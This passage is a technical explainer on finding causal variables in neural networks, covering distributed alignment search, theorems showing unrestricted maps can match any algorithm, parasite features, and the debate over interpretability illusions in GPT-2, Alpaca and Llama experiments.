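S selects the coordinates for the variable under test and zeros the rest, and K does the reverse. The formula combines the selected coordinates from the source with the other coordinates from the base, then converts the result back. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

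### Learning the rotation

We could read the right rotation off the weights of the 20-degree network, but in a trained network we have to search for it. The search is large even if we consider only sets of neurons and ignore slanted directions, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks.

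For each training example, the method picks a base and one or more sources. It performs the swap in the algorithm to get a target answer, then performs the corresponding swap in the network using the current rotation. The objective is to minimise the sum of

Loss(network's answer after the swap, algorithm's answer after the swap)

over many examples. Their loss function, cross-entropy, is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss.

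Distributed alignment search trains only the rotation and keeps the network's weights and the algorithm frozen. *Inducing Causal Structure*, by contrast, uses a similar objective to train the network itself. There, a single update to the weights raised the accuracy of the "P and Q" network from 81.25 to 100 per cent without changing its ordinary answers. This shows that a network can acquire a structure, whereas distributed alignment search looks for structure that a network already has.

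Unlike probe training, training the rotation depends on how the later layers respond to a swap, so a direction that predicts the variable but has no effect on the output doesn't reduce the loss.

Researchers still have to choose a layer and decide how many of the rotated coordinates make up each variable's subspace. A subspace that is too small may cover only part of the representation, like a1 without a2, while with one that is too large, the swap may carry other information along with the variable. Gradient descent can't choose the size because it must be fixed before the search begins, so Geiger and colleagues repeated the search with several sizes.

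### Results on the equality task

Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer networks, with 16 or 32 neurons in each layer, on the equality task. Every object was a random vector, and the networks had perfect accuracy even on objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then trained rotations on 640,000 swap examples for each of three hypotheses about what the network computes on the way to its answer. The ranges in the table cover both network widths and all subspace sizes. Half the answers were True and half were False, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

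| Variables in the algorithm | Accuracy in layer 1 | Accuracy in layer 2 | Accuracy in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 88–100% | 51–67% | 49–53% |
| Left equality only | 85–99% | 54–65% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 49–52% | 52–55% | 50–52% |

The first layer closely matches the obvious algorithm, and the match is perfect at the largest subspace size in the narrower network. The networks did not store these relations in separate neurons. A direct search over groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent for left and right equality in layer 1. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest alignment that used whole neurons gave 73 per cent, so the direct search had missed some good groups. That search considered only runs of adjacent neurons, which makes its 60 per cent a weak estimate of what whole neurons can achieve.

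Accuracy rose with subspace size. In the 16-neuron network, it was 88 per cent when each relation had one coordinate, 97 per cent with two, and 100 per cent with eight. With eight each, the two relations took up the entire layer, so the leftover group was empty. The perfect score therefore shows that the layer splits into two halves that act like the two relations, but it doesn't locate either relation very precisely. The two-coordinate result locates them more precisely, though with slightly lower accuracy.

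The published accuracies are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swap examples used to train the rotation. This is a limitation, although a rotation of 32 coordinates has far too few parameters to memorise 640,000 examples. It is also reassuring that the same search couldn't make the first layer behave as if it stored the identity of the first object, or find the two relations in the third layer. By the third layer, the network may already have combined the relations into an answer.

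A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because gradient descent can miss a good rotation. In the 16-neuron network with eight coordinates per variable, for example, the search for both relations reached 100 per cent, while the search for left equality alone reached only 90 per cent. Any rotation that works for both relations also works for left equality, so the second search missed a better rotation.

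Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the left-equality subspace contained the identities of the two objects, which later layers would then compare. They kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace to find the identity of the first object. The second rotation's accuracy was 50 to 51 per cent, no better than guessing. They conclude that the network had computed the relation itself. In a language model, however, the same test showed that an apparent relation between two words could be split into the words' separate identities.

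### What counts as a feature

In the general definition given by *Causal Abstraction*, an invertible map re-expresses the activations as new variables, which are features if one can intervene on them separately. This requires that interventions on two different features have the same result in either order, and that a second intervention on the same feature completely override the first. Single neurons and perpendicular directions both meet these conditions.

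This defines what kind of thing can be a feature but not which features matter, since every rotation of a layer gives a complete set of features. Specifying an algorithm narrows the choice. A feature is then the part of the re-expressed activations that behaves as one of the algorithm's variables under every tested swap. In the 20-degree network, y1 is a feature because it behaves as the variable P. We can intervene on the neuron h1 just as easily, but it isn't a feature because it doesn't behave as one of the algorithm's variables.

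Distributed alignment search restricts the map to rotations, which assumes that features lie along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues prefer a theory that also allows curved maps, in case some networks store variables in other ways. But a later theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, unrestricted maps let any network match any algorithm.

The definition can cover redundant copies if the researcher includes all of them. In the ticket network with the duplicate activation h3, swapping h1 alone sometimes left the price unchanged. If we assign both activations to "number of tickets" and swap them together, the price is always correct, so the two copies form one feature. A search limited to one location can't include a copy in another layer or at another word.

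The definition leaves out information that no variable in the algorithm represents, such as the day in the ticket network. In the hand-built equality network, a1 and a2 indicate how far apart the codes for two mismatched shapes are. A probe could recover this distance from the activations, and the distance slightly changes the score, but it never changes the answer. The algorithm has no variable for it, so the alignment treats all mismatches alike.

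The network may also depend on a variable that the algorithm omits. In the experiment on trained networks, one proposed algorithm had left equality as its only intermediate variable and computed everything else in the final step. This algorithm was correct but incomplete, and it reached up to 99 per cent accuracy in the first layer. Right equality isn't a feature under this algorithm, even though the network can't solve the task without it. It becomes one only when the researcher adds it to the algorithm as a second variable and repeats the search.

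## Proofs and random-network tests: when any network fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, although causal abstraction allows any invertible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under a few conditions, researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. If a feature is whatever plays the role of a variable in a matching algorithm, such a network has a feature for every variable in any algorithm for the task.

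### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including nested ones, where the replacement value comes from a run that itself contains a swap. It depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list all the possible inputs one after another | For texts and digital images, but not for vectors of arbitrary real numbers |
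| Distinct states | Two different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer | With probability 1 in a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output, whether or not any input produces those activations | Usually in language models, though theory allows exceptions |
| Enough room | Each variable can have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer | For large networks and reasonably small algorithms |
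| Correct answers | The network solves the task on every input | At best approximately, for trained networks |

The proof depends most on the assumption that no two inputs produce the same activations. Every layer then holds complete information about the input, even if some of it is faint or unused by later layers. A powerful enough map can recover that information and give it a causal role.

### How the proof works

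Suppose a layer has to hold one variable, Y. The proof constructs a map with a coordinate for Y and at least one leftover coordinate. For the activations that inputs produce, the map gives each input a unique number in every coordinate. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. Y's coordinate then identifies the entire input, so the translation rule can look up the right value of Y.

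A swap combines Y's coordinate from the source with the leftover coordinate from the base. In general no input produces this combination, so the proof can choose which activations it stands for. The two coordinates identify both inputs, which determine the algorithm's answer, and the proof picks activations that make the later layers give that answer. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so the proof can always assign each combination its own unused activations, which keeps the map invertible.

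The ticket network, which charges 3·h1 and ignores the day, h2, shows how this relabelling works. Consider an absurd algorithm that stores the day in a variable E, compares E with the day on the order, and charges 3 euros a ticket if they agree and nothing if they don't. They agree on every ordinary order, so the algorithm always gives the right price. But copying E from an order for a different day should reduce the price to 0. Copying h2 doesn't do this, so h2 does not play the role of E. An unrestricted map can still produce a match for orders A and B:

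| Base | Source of E | New coordinates (leftover, E) | Activations (h1, h2) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (1, 1) | (2, 5) | 6 |
| B | B | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | 12 |
| A | B | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| B | A | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 |

The orders fix the activations for A with A and B with B. The other two pairs of activations can be any two different pairs with h1 = 0. Whoever fills in the table must already know the algorithm's answers. All four prices then match the algorithm, even though the network never compares E with the day.

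A linear map, such as a rotation, could not produce this match. Under a linear map, copying a coordinate from B into A and copying it from A into B shift the activations by equal and opposite amounts. If one swap lowered the price, the other would have to raise it by the same amount, but the algorithm lowers it both times.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting, so they ran experiments to see what training can find in practice.

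### Experiments with more powerful maps

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they are and searched for groups of them. The linear maps are essentially the rotations of distributed alignment search. The non-linear maps are reversible networks, neural networks whose input can be calculated exactly from their output. They measured interchange intervention accuracy on examples they had not used to train the maps.

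They began with the hierarchical equality task and a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations as the maps, the match with the two equality relations was much worse in the third layer, as in the original study. With reversible networks as the maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so these more powerful maps gave no evidence about where the network holds the relations. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

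The second task was indirect object identification. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi finding a mango, a language model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, by swapping half of the re-expressed coordinates in a middle layer.

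| Network | Can it do the task? | Accuracy with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect for the equality relations |
| Equality network, random weights | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia 160M and 410M, trained | Yes | Perfect or nearly so |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| All four Pythia models, random weights | No | 100% |

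The theorem assumes that the network answers correctly, so it doesn't cover several of these networks. The results are still possible because the proof needs that assumption only for runs without a swap. In those runs, applying the map and then its inverse returns the original activations, so a wrong answer stays wrong. A swap between different inputs can create new activations, and the map can send these to activations that produce the right answer. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only the runs with swaps, so it can reach 100 per cent for a network that can't do the task. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy would rule out these cases, but not an arbitrary match to a network that does solve the task.

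Pythia 410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Because of this, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think the model represents the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task.

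When the researchers repeated the experiment on five other versions of Pythia 410M with different random starting weights, they found no good match for one trained model that had learned the task. They suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough.

The maps failed most clearly on the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object in the equality task. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. A reversible network could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but with 1.28 million its training accuracy never exceeded 55 per cent. The trained equality network seems to meet the assumption of distinct states, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs produced the same activations, but some of the differences were tiny. In the third layer, the closest pair of inputs that differed in an equality relation was about 45 times as far apart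 as the closest pair that agreed on both relations. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was about 2. The equality network had nearly erased what distinguishes one matching pair from another, and the reversible network apparently lacked the capacity to recover it.

Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to follow a known algorithm, so that they could check the maps against a correct answer. The task was to decide whether pairs 1 and 2 both match or pairs 2 and 3 both match. One algorithm computes these two conditions separately. Another computes whether pair 2 matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does. The researchers trained each network to follow one of these algorithms in its second layer. With rotations as the maps, that algorithm got a perfect score in that layer, while the other scored only about 75 or 65 per cent, depending on which algorithm the network was trained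 to follow. With reversible networks, which are more flexible maps, this difference almost disappeared, so the researchers could no longer use the scores to identify the algorithm they had built in.

### An old argument about implementation

Philosophers have long debated what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. On a simple view, a system implements a computation if one can map its states to the computation's states so that the steps correspond. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this view makes implementation trivial. A rock that passes through a series of distinct physical states would implement any program with that many steps, because one can label each state with the corresponding step of the program. David Chalmers responded in 1996 by requiring each part of a computational state to correspond to a part of the physical system, with matching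 causal relations between the parts.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument. The matches it guarantees have separate parts and respond correctly to interventions, so they plausibly also satisfy the earlier causal accounts. In their own account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is permitted. They first re-express the network's variables with a map from this class, which they call a translation, and then group the new variables to form the algorithm's variables. If this succeeds, the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the network. So every network implements every algorithm only if the class has no restrictions.

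They illustrate the problem with a circuit for the equality task. One node, D1, records whether the left pair matches, but no other node uses it. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Now define B1 as D1, and B2 as true when D1 and D2 agree. B1 is then true exactly when the left pair matches, and B2 exactly when the right pair does. The output is true exactly when B1 and B2 agree, so in these new variables the circuit follows the two-step algorithm.

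Suppose that both pairs match and we want to make B1 false. Changing D1 alone leaves the output true, because D2 doesn't depend on D1. We also have to replace the rule for D2 with one that makes D2 true only when the right pair doesn't match. The output then becomes false, as the algorithm predicts. The intervention on B1 therefore rewrites part of the circuit and gives an unused record of left equality a causal role.

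Geiger and colleagues are willing to call even such cases implementation, in a minimal sense. Anyone who has the map can bring about every outcome in the algorithm and can change one variable without disturbing the others. If the aim is only to control a fixed system on a fixed set of inputs, Geiger and colleagues think little more is needed. This control is real, but in the ticket example it comes from a table that already contains the answers. The table shows which activations lead to which prices, but not how the network arrives at a price.

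Geiger and colleagues think the trivial cases lack explanations that extend to new situations. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, we can predict the child will also solve it with arrows. A map fitted to shapes and faces supports that prediction only if the system itself assigns arrows to the same internal states. The same applies to predictions about what a network will do after further training. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

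Under this reply, the choice of maps depends on what one wants to explain, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system. They also say the required maps are too difficult to learn, even with reversible networks. That matches the results for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not those for the random Pythia models, where reversible networks reached 100 per cent. So researchers can't rely on the trivial maps being hard to find.

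### Why linear maps are not enough

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, but this could miss variables that some networks store in other ways. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols and store each symbol's position in the length of a vector rather than its direction.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Each coordinate of a linear map has a direction along which it reads the activations and a direction along which a swap changes them. These directions are the same for a single coordinate of a rotation but can differ in other linear maps, so a swap can read one quantity and change another.

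In the ticket network, suppose the new coordinates are u = h2 and v = h1 − h2, and an algorithm stores the day as E and charges 3·tickets + 3·(E − day). On ordinary orders E equals the day, so the algorithm gives the right price. Suppose we then copy u from order A, which is for the 5th, into order B, which is for four tickets on the 1st. In the network, v stays at 3, so h1 becomes 3 + 5 = 8 and the price is 24. In the algorithm, E becomes 5, so the price is 3·4 + 3·(5 − 1), which is also 24. The two prices match for every pair of orders, even though the network doesn't use the day to compute the price.

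Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a variable a parasite feature. In their thought experiment, someone adds a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves as before. But a linear map can combine the neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Changing the subject's gender then appears to change "is" to "are".

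They proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by a yes-or-no property and another controls the output, provided the two directions are not parallel and each class of inputs is compact enough. The two directions need not be related. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for parasite features in trained models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. In Pythia 1B, they found a map that made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, even though gender doesn't affect verb number in English.

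The other main example is whether to carry in addition, a variable that researchers might well propose. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying 1 to the tens, because 7 + 4 = 11. If a model stores this variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99 per cent of these problems. The slightly more flexible maps found one that passed the swap test.

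Two further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite. In the first, ablating the two dimensions that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent. The small loss is not conclusive, because other components may have compensated. In the second, the researchers trained new maps to make the carry information change the answer by other amounts. The maps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. Carrying should change the answer by 10, so the method's success is little evidence that the model carries if it can produce a change of 7 just as easily. The model may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

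### Other ways to restrict the match

Another option is to allow any kind of map but penalise complexity. Researchers who faced the same choice with probes proposed, besides comparing scores on random labels, reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity or preferring the probe that gives the shortest overall description of the labels. These methods all rely on the network's own variables being simple by the chosen measure. None determines how to weigh accuracy against complexity, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A penalty would also do little against parasite features, since the maps used to find them are only slightly more complex than rotations.

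Testing on new inputs is more informative if they exclude whatever the map might have memorised. In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to a random Pythia 410M, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the non-linear match remained perfect and the linear one fairly good. This difference is the best evidence that a flexible map can reflect something about the trained model, but the test depends on knowing that the map might have memorised names.

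Testing on new words does not always expose a parasite feature. *Parasite Features* describes a map trained to make a sentence's topic, entertainment or food, control whether Llama 3.1 8B judged the sentence positive or negative. With nouns and adjectives not used in training, swapping the topic still made the intended judgement 37 times more likely relative to the alternative, on average. The model may well distinguish the two topics for other purposes, so the swap can generalise to new words even if topic has no role in the model's judgement.

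Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the same kind of map succeeds there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced. This control assumes that the random network lacks the variable but is otherwise a fair comparison. It would have exposed the maps that matched random Pythia models perfectly. It would be less likely to expose a parasite feature. Such a feature depends on a direction that controls the output in a specific way, and a network may acquire that direction only through training. For parasite features, a better control keeps the trained network but tests it against an algorithm it almost certainly doesn't follow, as the researchers did when they made the carry change the answer by 7.

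## Interventions on trained language models: causal variables found and disputed

Researchers searching for causal variables in language models mostly use rotations. They have found several variables that do well on the swap test, but they disagree about what they can infer from this about how the model ordinarily works.

### Comparing prices in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if a price fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. Trying one subspace size after another is impractical in a layer with 4,096 activations, so they let training adjust the size along with the rotation.

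They tested four algorithms that all solve the task. Each accuracy below is the highest across the layers, word positions and training runs they tried.

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Interchange intervention accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | About 50% |
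| The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | About 60% |
| The two limits, stored as one unit | 72% | About 60% |

The first algorithm is an incomplete version of the second, so the two high scores don't conflict. Accuracy can exceed 85 per cent because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would have got wrong.

The rotations also worked on prompts unlike those used to train them. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 94 per cent on that range and 95 per cent on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. Accuracy for the two-comparison algorithm was still 83 per cent when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and when they changed the answers from yes and no to true and false. These tests matter because the same search on a network with random weights scored up to 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but its score fell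 to 0 on the new prompts.

### Adding months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared two algorithms that a language model could use to work out what month is six months after August. Both give the same answers on ordinary inputs. Language models are known to arrange the months in a circle in their activations, so a model could move six steps around the circle. It could also add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second algorithm. They studied months, weekdays and hours, on which the model was 82, 92 and 97 per cent accurate when the question went no further than one full cycle.

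They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs, the starting month and the number of months to add. At the last word of the prompt, just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap either one with over 95 per cent accuracy. Just after that block, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work. The search gave similar results for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

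They then swapped states between tasks. Copying the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly. The reverse swap, from month questions into addition problems, is a better test of whether the model had already converted its sum to a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, which wouldn't happen if it had, since both mean September. The model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. The extra 100 surprised the researchers, who suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit when sums are this small.

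The swaps also showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. When the model had wrongly answered a month question, such as what month is twenty months after October, copying the state into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of swaps. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

Probes can decode the circle of months, but the addition in layer 18 doesn't seem to use it. They found the circle at the word for the starting month in every part of the network. At the last word, where the addition takes place, they found a circle for the answer only in layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, the sum appears instead as positions on several other circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 14 is at position 4 on the circle with period 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these positions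 on plain addition and used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation.

They traced most of that MLP block's contribution to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of its neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the block to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. They studied one model and didn't explain how later layers convert a sum such as 14 into February.

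### Comparing methods on the same variables

Each of these studies used its own task and method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on fixed sets of swaps. One variable in the benchmark is whether to carry in two-digit addition, which *Parasite Features* also examined.

The table gives the accuracy of four methods on three variables in Llama-3.1 8B, each in its best layer. Distributed alignment search learns new directions. Two methods select from existing units, one from neurons and the other from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth swaps the entire state.

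| Variable | Alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Entire state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Whether to carry | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

Alignment search has an advantage because it can build directions to fit the algorithm. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since the researchers selected both in the same way. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder features, which were trained to reconstruct activations, gave no better access to these variables than neurons did.

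The carry result is weak for Llama and no better than chance for Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. The clocks found by Feucht and colleagues make it more plausible that Llama has no carry variable, because a model that adds by combining positions on clocks may never need to carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark used non-linear methods and improved substantially on the earlier results for causal variables. Because unrestricted maps can match any algorithm, these gains alone do not show that the model uses the variable.

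### Predicting answers to new kinds of input

Such evidence can come from testing whether a variable helps predict something other than the result of a swap. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they changed the form of its questions. They took the state of a causal variable from the new question and inserted it into runs on familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model had computed the variable in its usual way, the inserted state should change the familiar answers as the algorithm predicts. The more often this happened, the more likely they judged the new answer to be correct.

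They scored each method by how often it ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a version of the price task, a probe trained to predict correctness from the last word of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar questions. When they changed the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while the score of the swap-based method fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. A correctness probe applied to the causal variable scored 0.693 on the new format, so most of the advantage in this case came from the swaps rather than from locating the variable.

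The swap method outperformed the other methods tested in eight of ten cases, which covered five tasks with two kinds of change each. It raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better prediction on familiar questions, but not as accuracy approached 100 per cent. Some states in early layers passed almost every swap test but still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these states easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Their method can therefore distinguish variables that the swap test ranks equally.

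### A direction made from two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can succeed even when the direction it changes plays no causal role in the model's ordinary runs. The direction may combine an inert part, which carries the information but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays constant.

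Their argument is easiest to follow in a ticket network where the number of tickets, t, reaches the price by a direct route. A side layer has two activations, p and q. The first is a copy of t that no later layer reads. The second is always 0, although a later layer would respond if it changed:

price = 3·t + 0·p + 6·q.

Order A is for two tickets, so the side layer holds (2, 0) and the price is 6. Order B is for four, which gives (4, 0) and a price of 12. Now consider the diagonal direction, halfway between the p and q axes. Its unit vector is v = (1, 1)/√2. Order A extends 2/√2 along it and order B extends 4/√2. To swap this coordinate, we add the difference, 2/√2, times v to order A's activations:

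(2, 0) + (2/√2)·(1, 1)/√2 = (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1).

The new price is 3·2 + 6·1 = 12, which is exactly order B's price.

| Part of the side layer copied from B into A | Activations (p, q) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 6 |
| p | (4, 0) | 6 |
| q | (2, 0) | 6 |
| Both p and q | (4, 0) | 6 |
| The diagonal direction | (3, 1) | 12 |

The diagonal passes the swap test for every pair of orders, yet copying the whole side layer, which includes the diagonal, has no effect. The swap takes the difference between the orders from p and adds half of it to q, where it affects the price.

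Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Previous work had shown that some attention heads write the order of the names to the residual stream, and that heads in later layers read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them and contributes little. The researchers searched for a direction that carries the order of the names, first among the block's hidden activations and then in the residual stream after it. They measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell when they swapped the value along that direction. A fall of 100 per cent means the preference disappeared, and a larger fall means the model came to prefer the wrong name.

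| What they swapped | In the MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the inert part, and swapping everything slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. An MLP block of this kind has many inert directions. This one has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the search can succeed without anything the block has learned.

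### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such directions illusions. They see the directions as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the inert part is a bad test because it can reject a direction that everyone accepts. Makelov and colleagues' own toy network has three activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is the third plus twice the second. The third activation clearly carries the signal. If x is 1 and we copy the third activation from a run where x is 5, the output becomes 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the inert part of this direction and repeat the swap, the output is only 1.8.

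The calculation uses the shorter vector left after removing the inert part, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. If the vector is scaled back up to length 1, the output is 5 again, and the test rejects neither the third activation nor the suspicious direction in this network. The output depends on only one direction of the layer, so every direction that affects the output becomes the same one once its inert part is removed. The test rejects the diagonal in the ticket example only because the direct route lies outside the side layer.

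The disagreement therefore turns partly on where one draws the boundaries. We can describe the side layer by the sum s = p + q and the difference d = p − q, and then the price is

price = 3·t + 3·s − 3·d.

On ordinary orders, s and d both equal t, so their effects cancel. On this description, the layer holds two working copies of the number of tickets, and the diagonal swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this reading is possible but think it unlikely in real models. Strong effects that cancel almost exactly should be rare, they argue, and the reading would imply that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components is involved in the task. They acknowledge that their argument assumes MLP blocks and attention heads are meaningful units.

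The other objections concern the experiments. The swap in GPT-2's MLP block made the model choose the other name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a swap can halve a preference without changing any answer, for instance by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the measure, but here GPT-2 clearly favoured the right name, by odds of about 33 to 1. Halving that preference on a logarithmic scale would bring the odds down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share such a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

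Makelov and colleagues had also reported misleading directions for factual recall, where a swap made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only return the answer from the other run, which would make both the algorithm and the match with it uninteresting. This objection is stronger than the one about names, because Makelov and colleagues tested their directions for names on new names and sentence patterns.

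Both groups found a direction for name order in the residual stream that works well, with interchange accuracies of about 70 to 75 per cent. They also agree that directions like the one in the MLP block are probably common.

### States the network doesn't reach by itself

After the diagonal swap, q is 1, although every order makes it 0. As in the "P and Q" network, the swap has created a combination that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so about 41 per cent too far out. They prove that, for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, some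 swaps of single coordinates will leave the ordinary range if one tries enough of them.

They also measured the problem in trained models for three methods: shifting activations along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the version of alignment search used on Alpaca. Each method produced states that differed from ordinary states more than two samples of ordinary states differed from each other. The researchers say this doesn't by itself make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

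Some departures are harmless. An unusual value along a direction can't affect the output if later layers don't respond to that direction, and its size doesn't matter if they respond only to its sign. A departure is harmful when it activates a route that ordinary inputs don't, as the diagonal swap does. It may also change the model's behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. The diagonal swap is adequate for controlling the ticket price, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally sets it.

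They propose adding a term to the search that penalises swapped states that differ from ordinary ones. In the Alpaca experiment, this brought the states closer to the ordinary range without reducing accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a modified version also made swaps work better under conditions not used in training. The first result suggests that the swaps in the price-comparison study didn't need the more unusual states to succeed.

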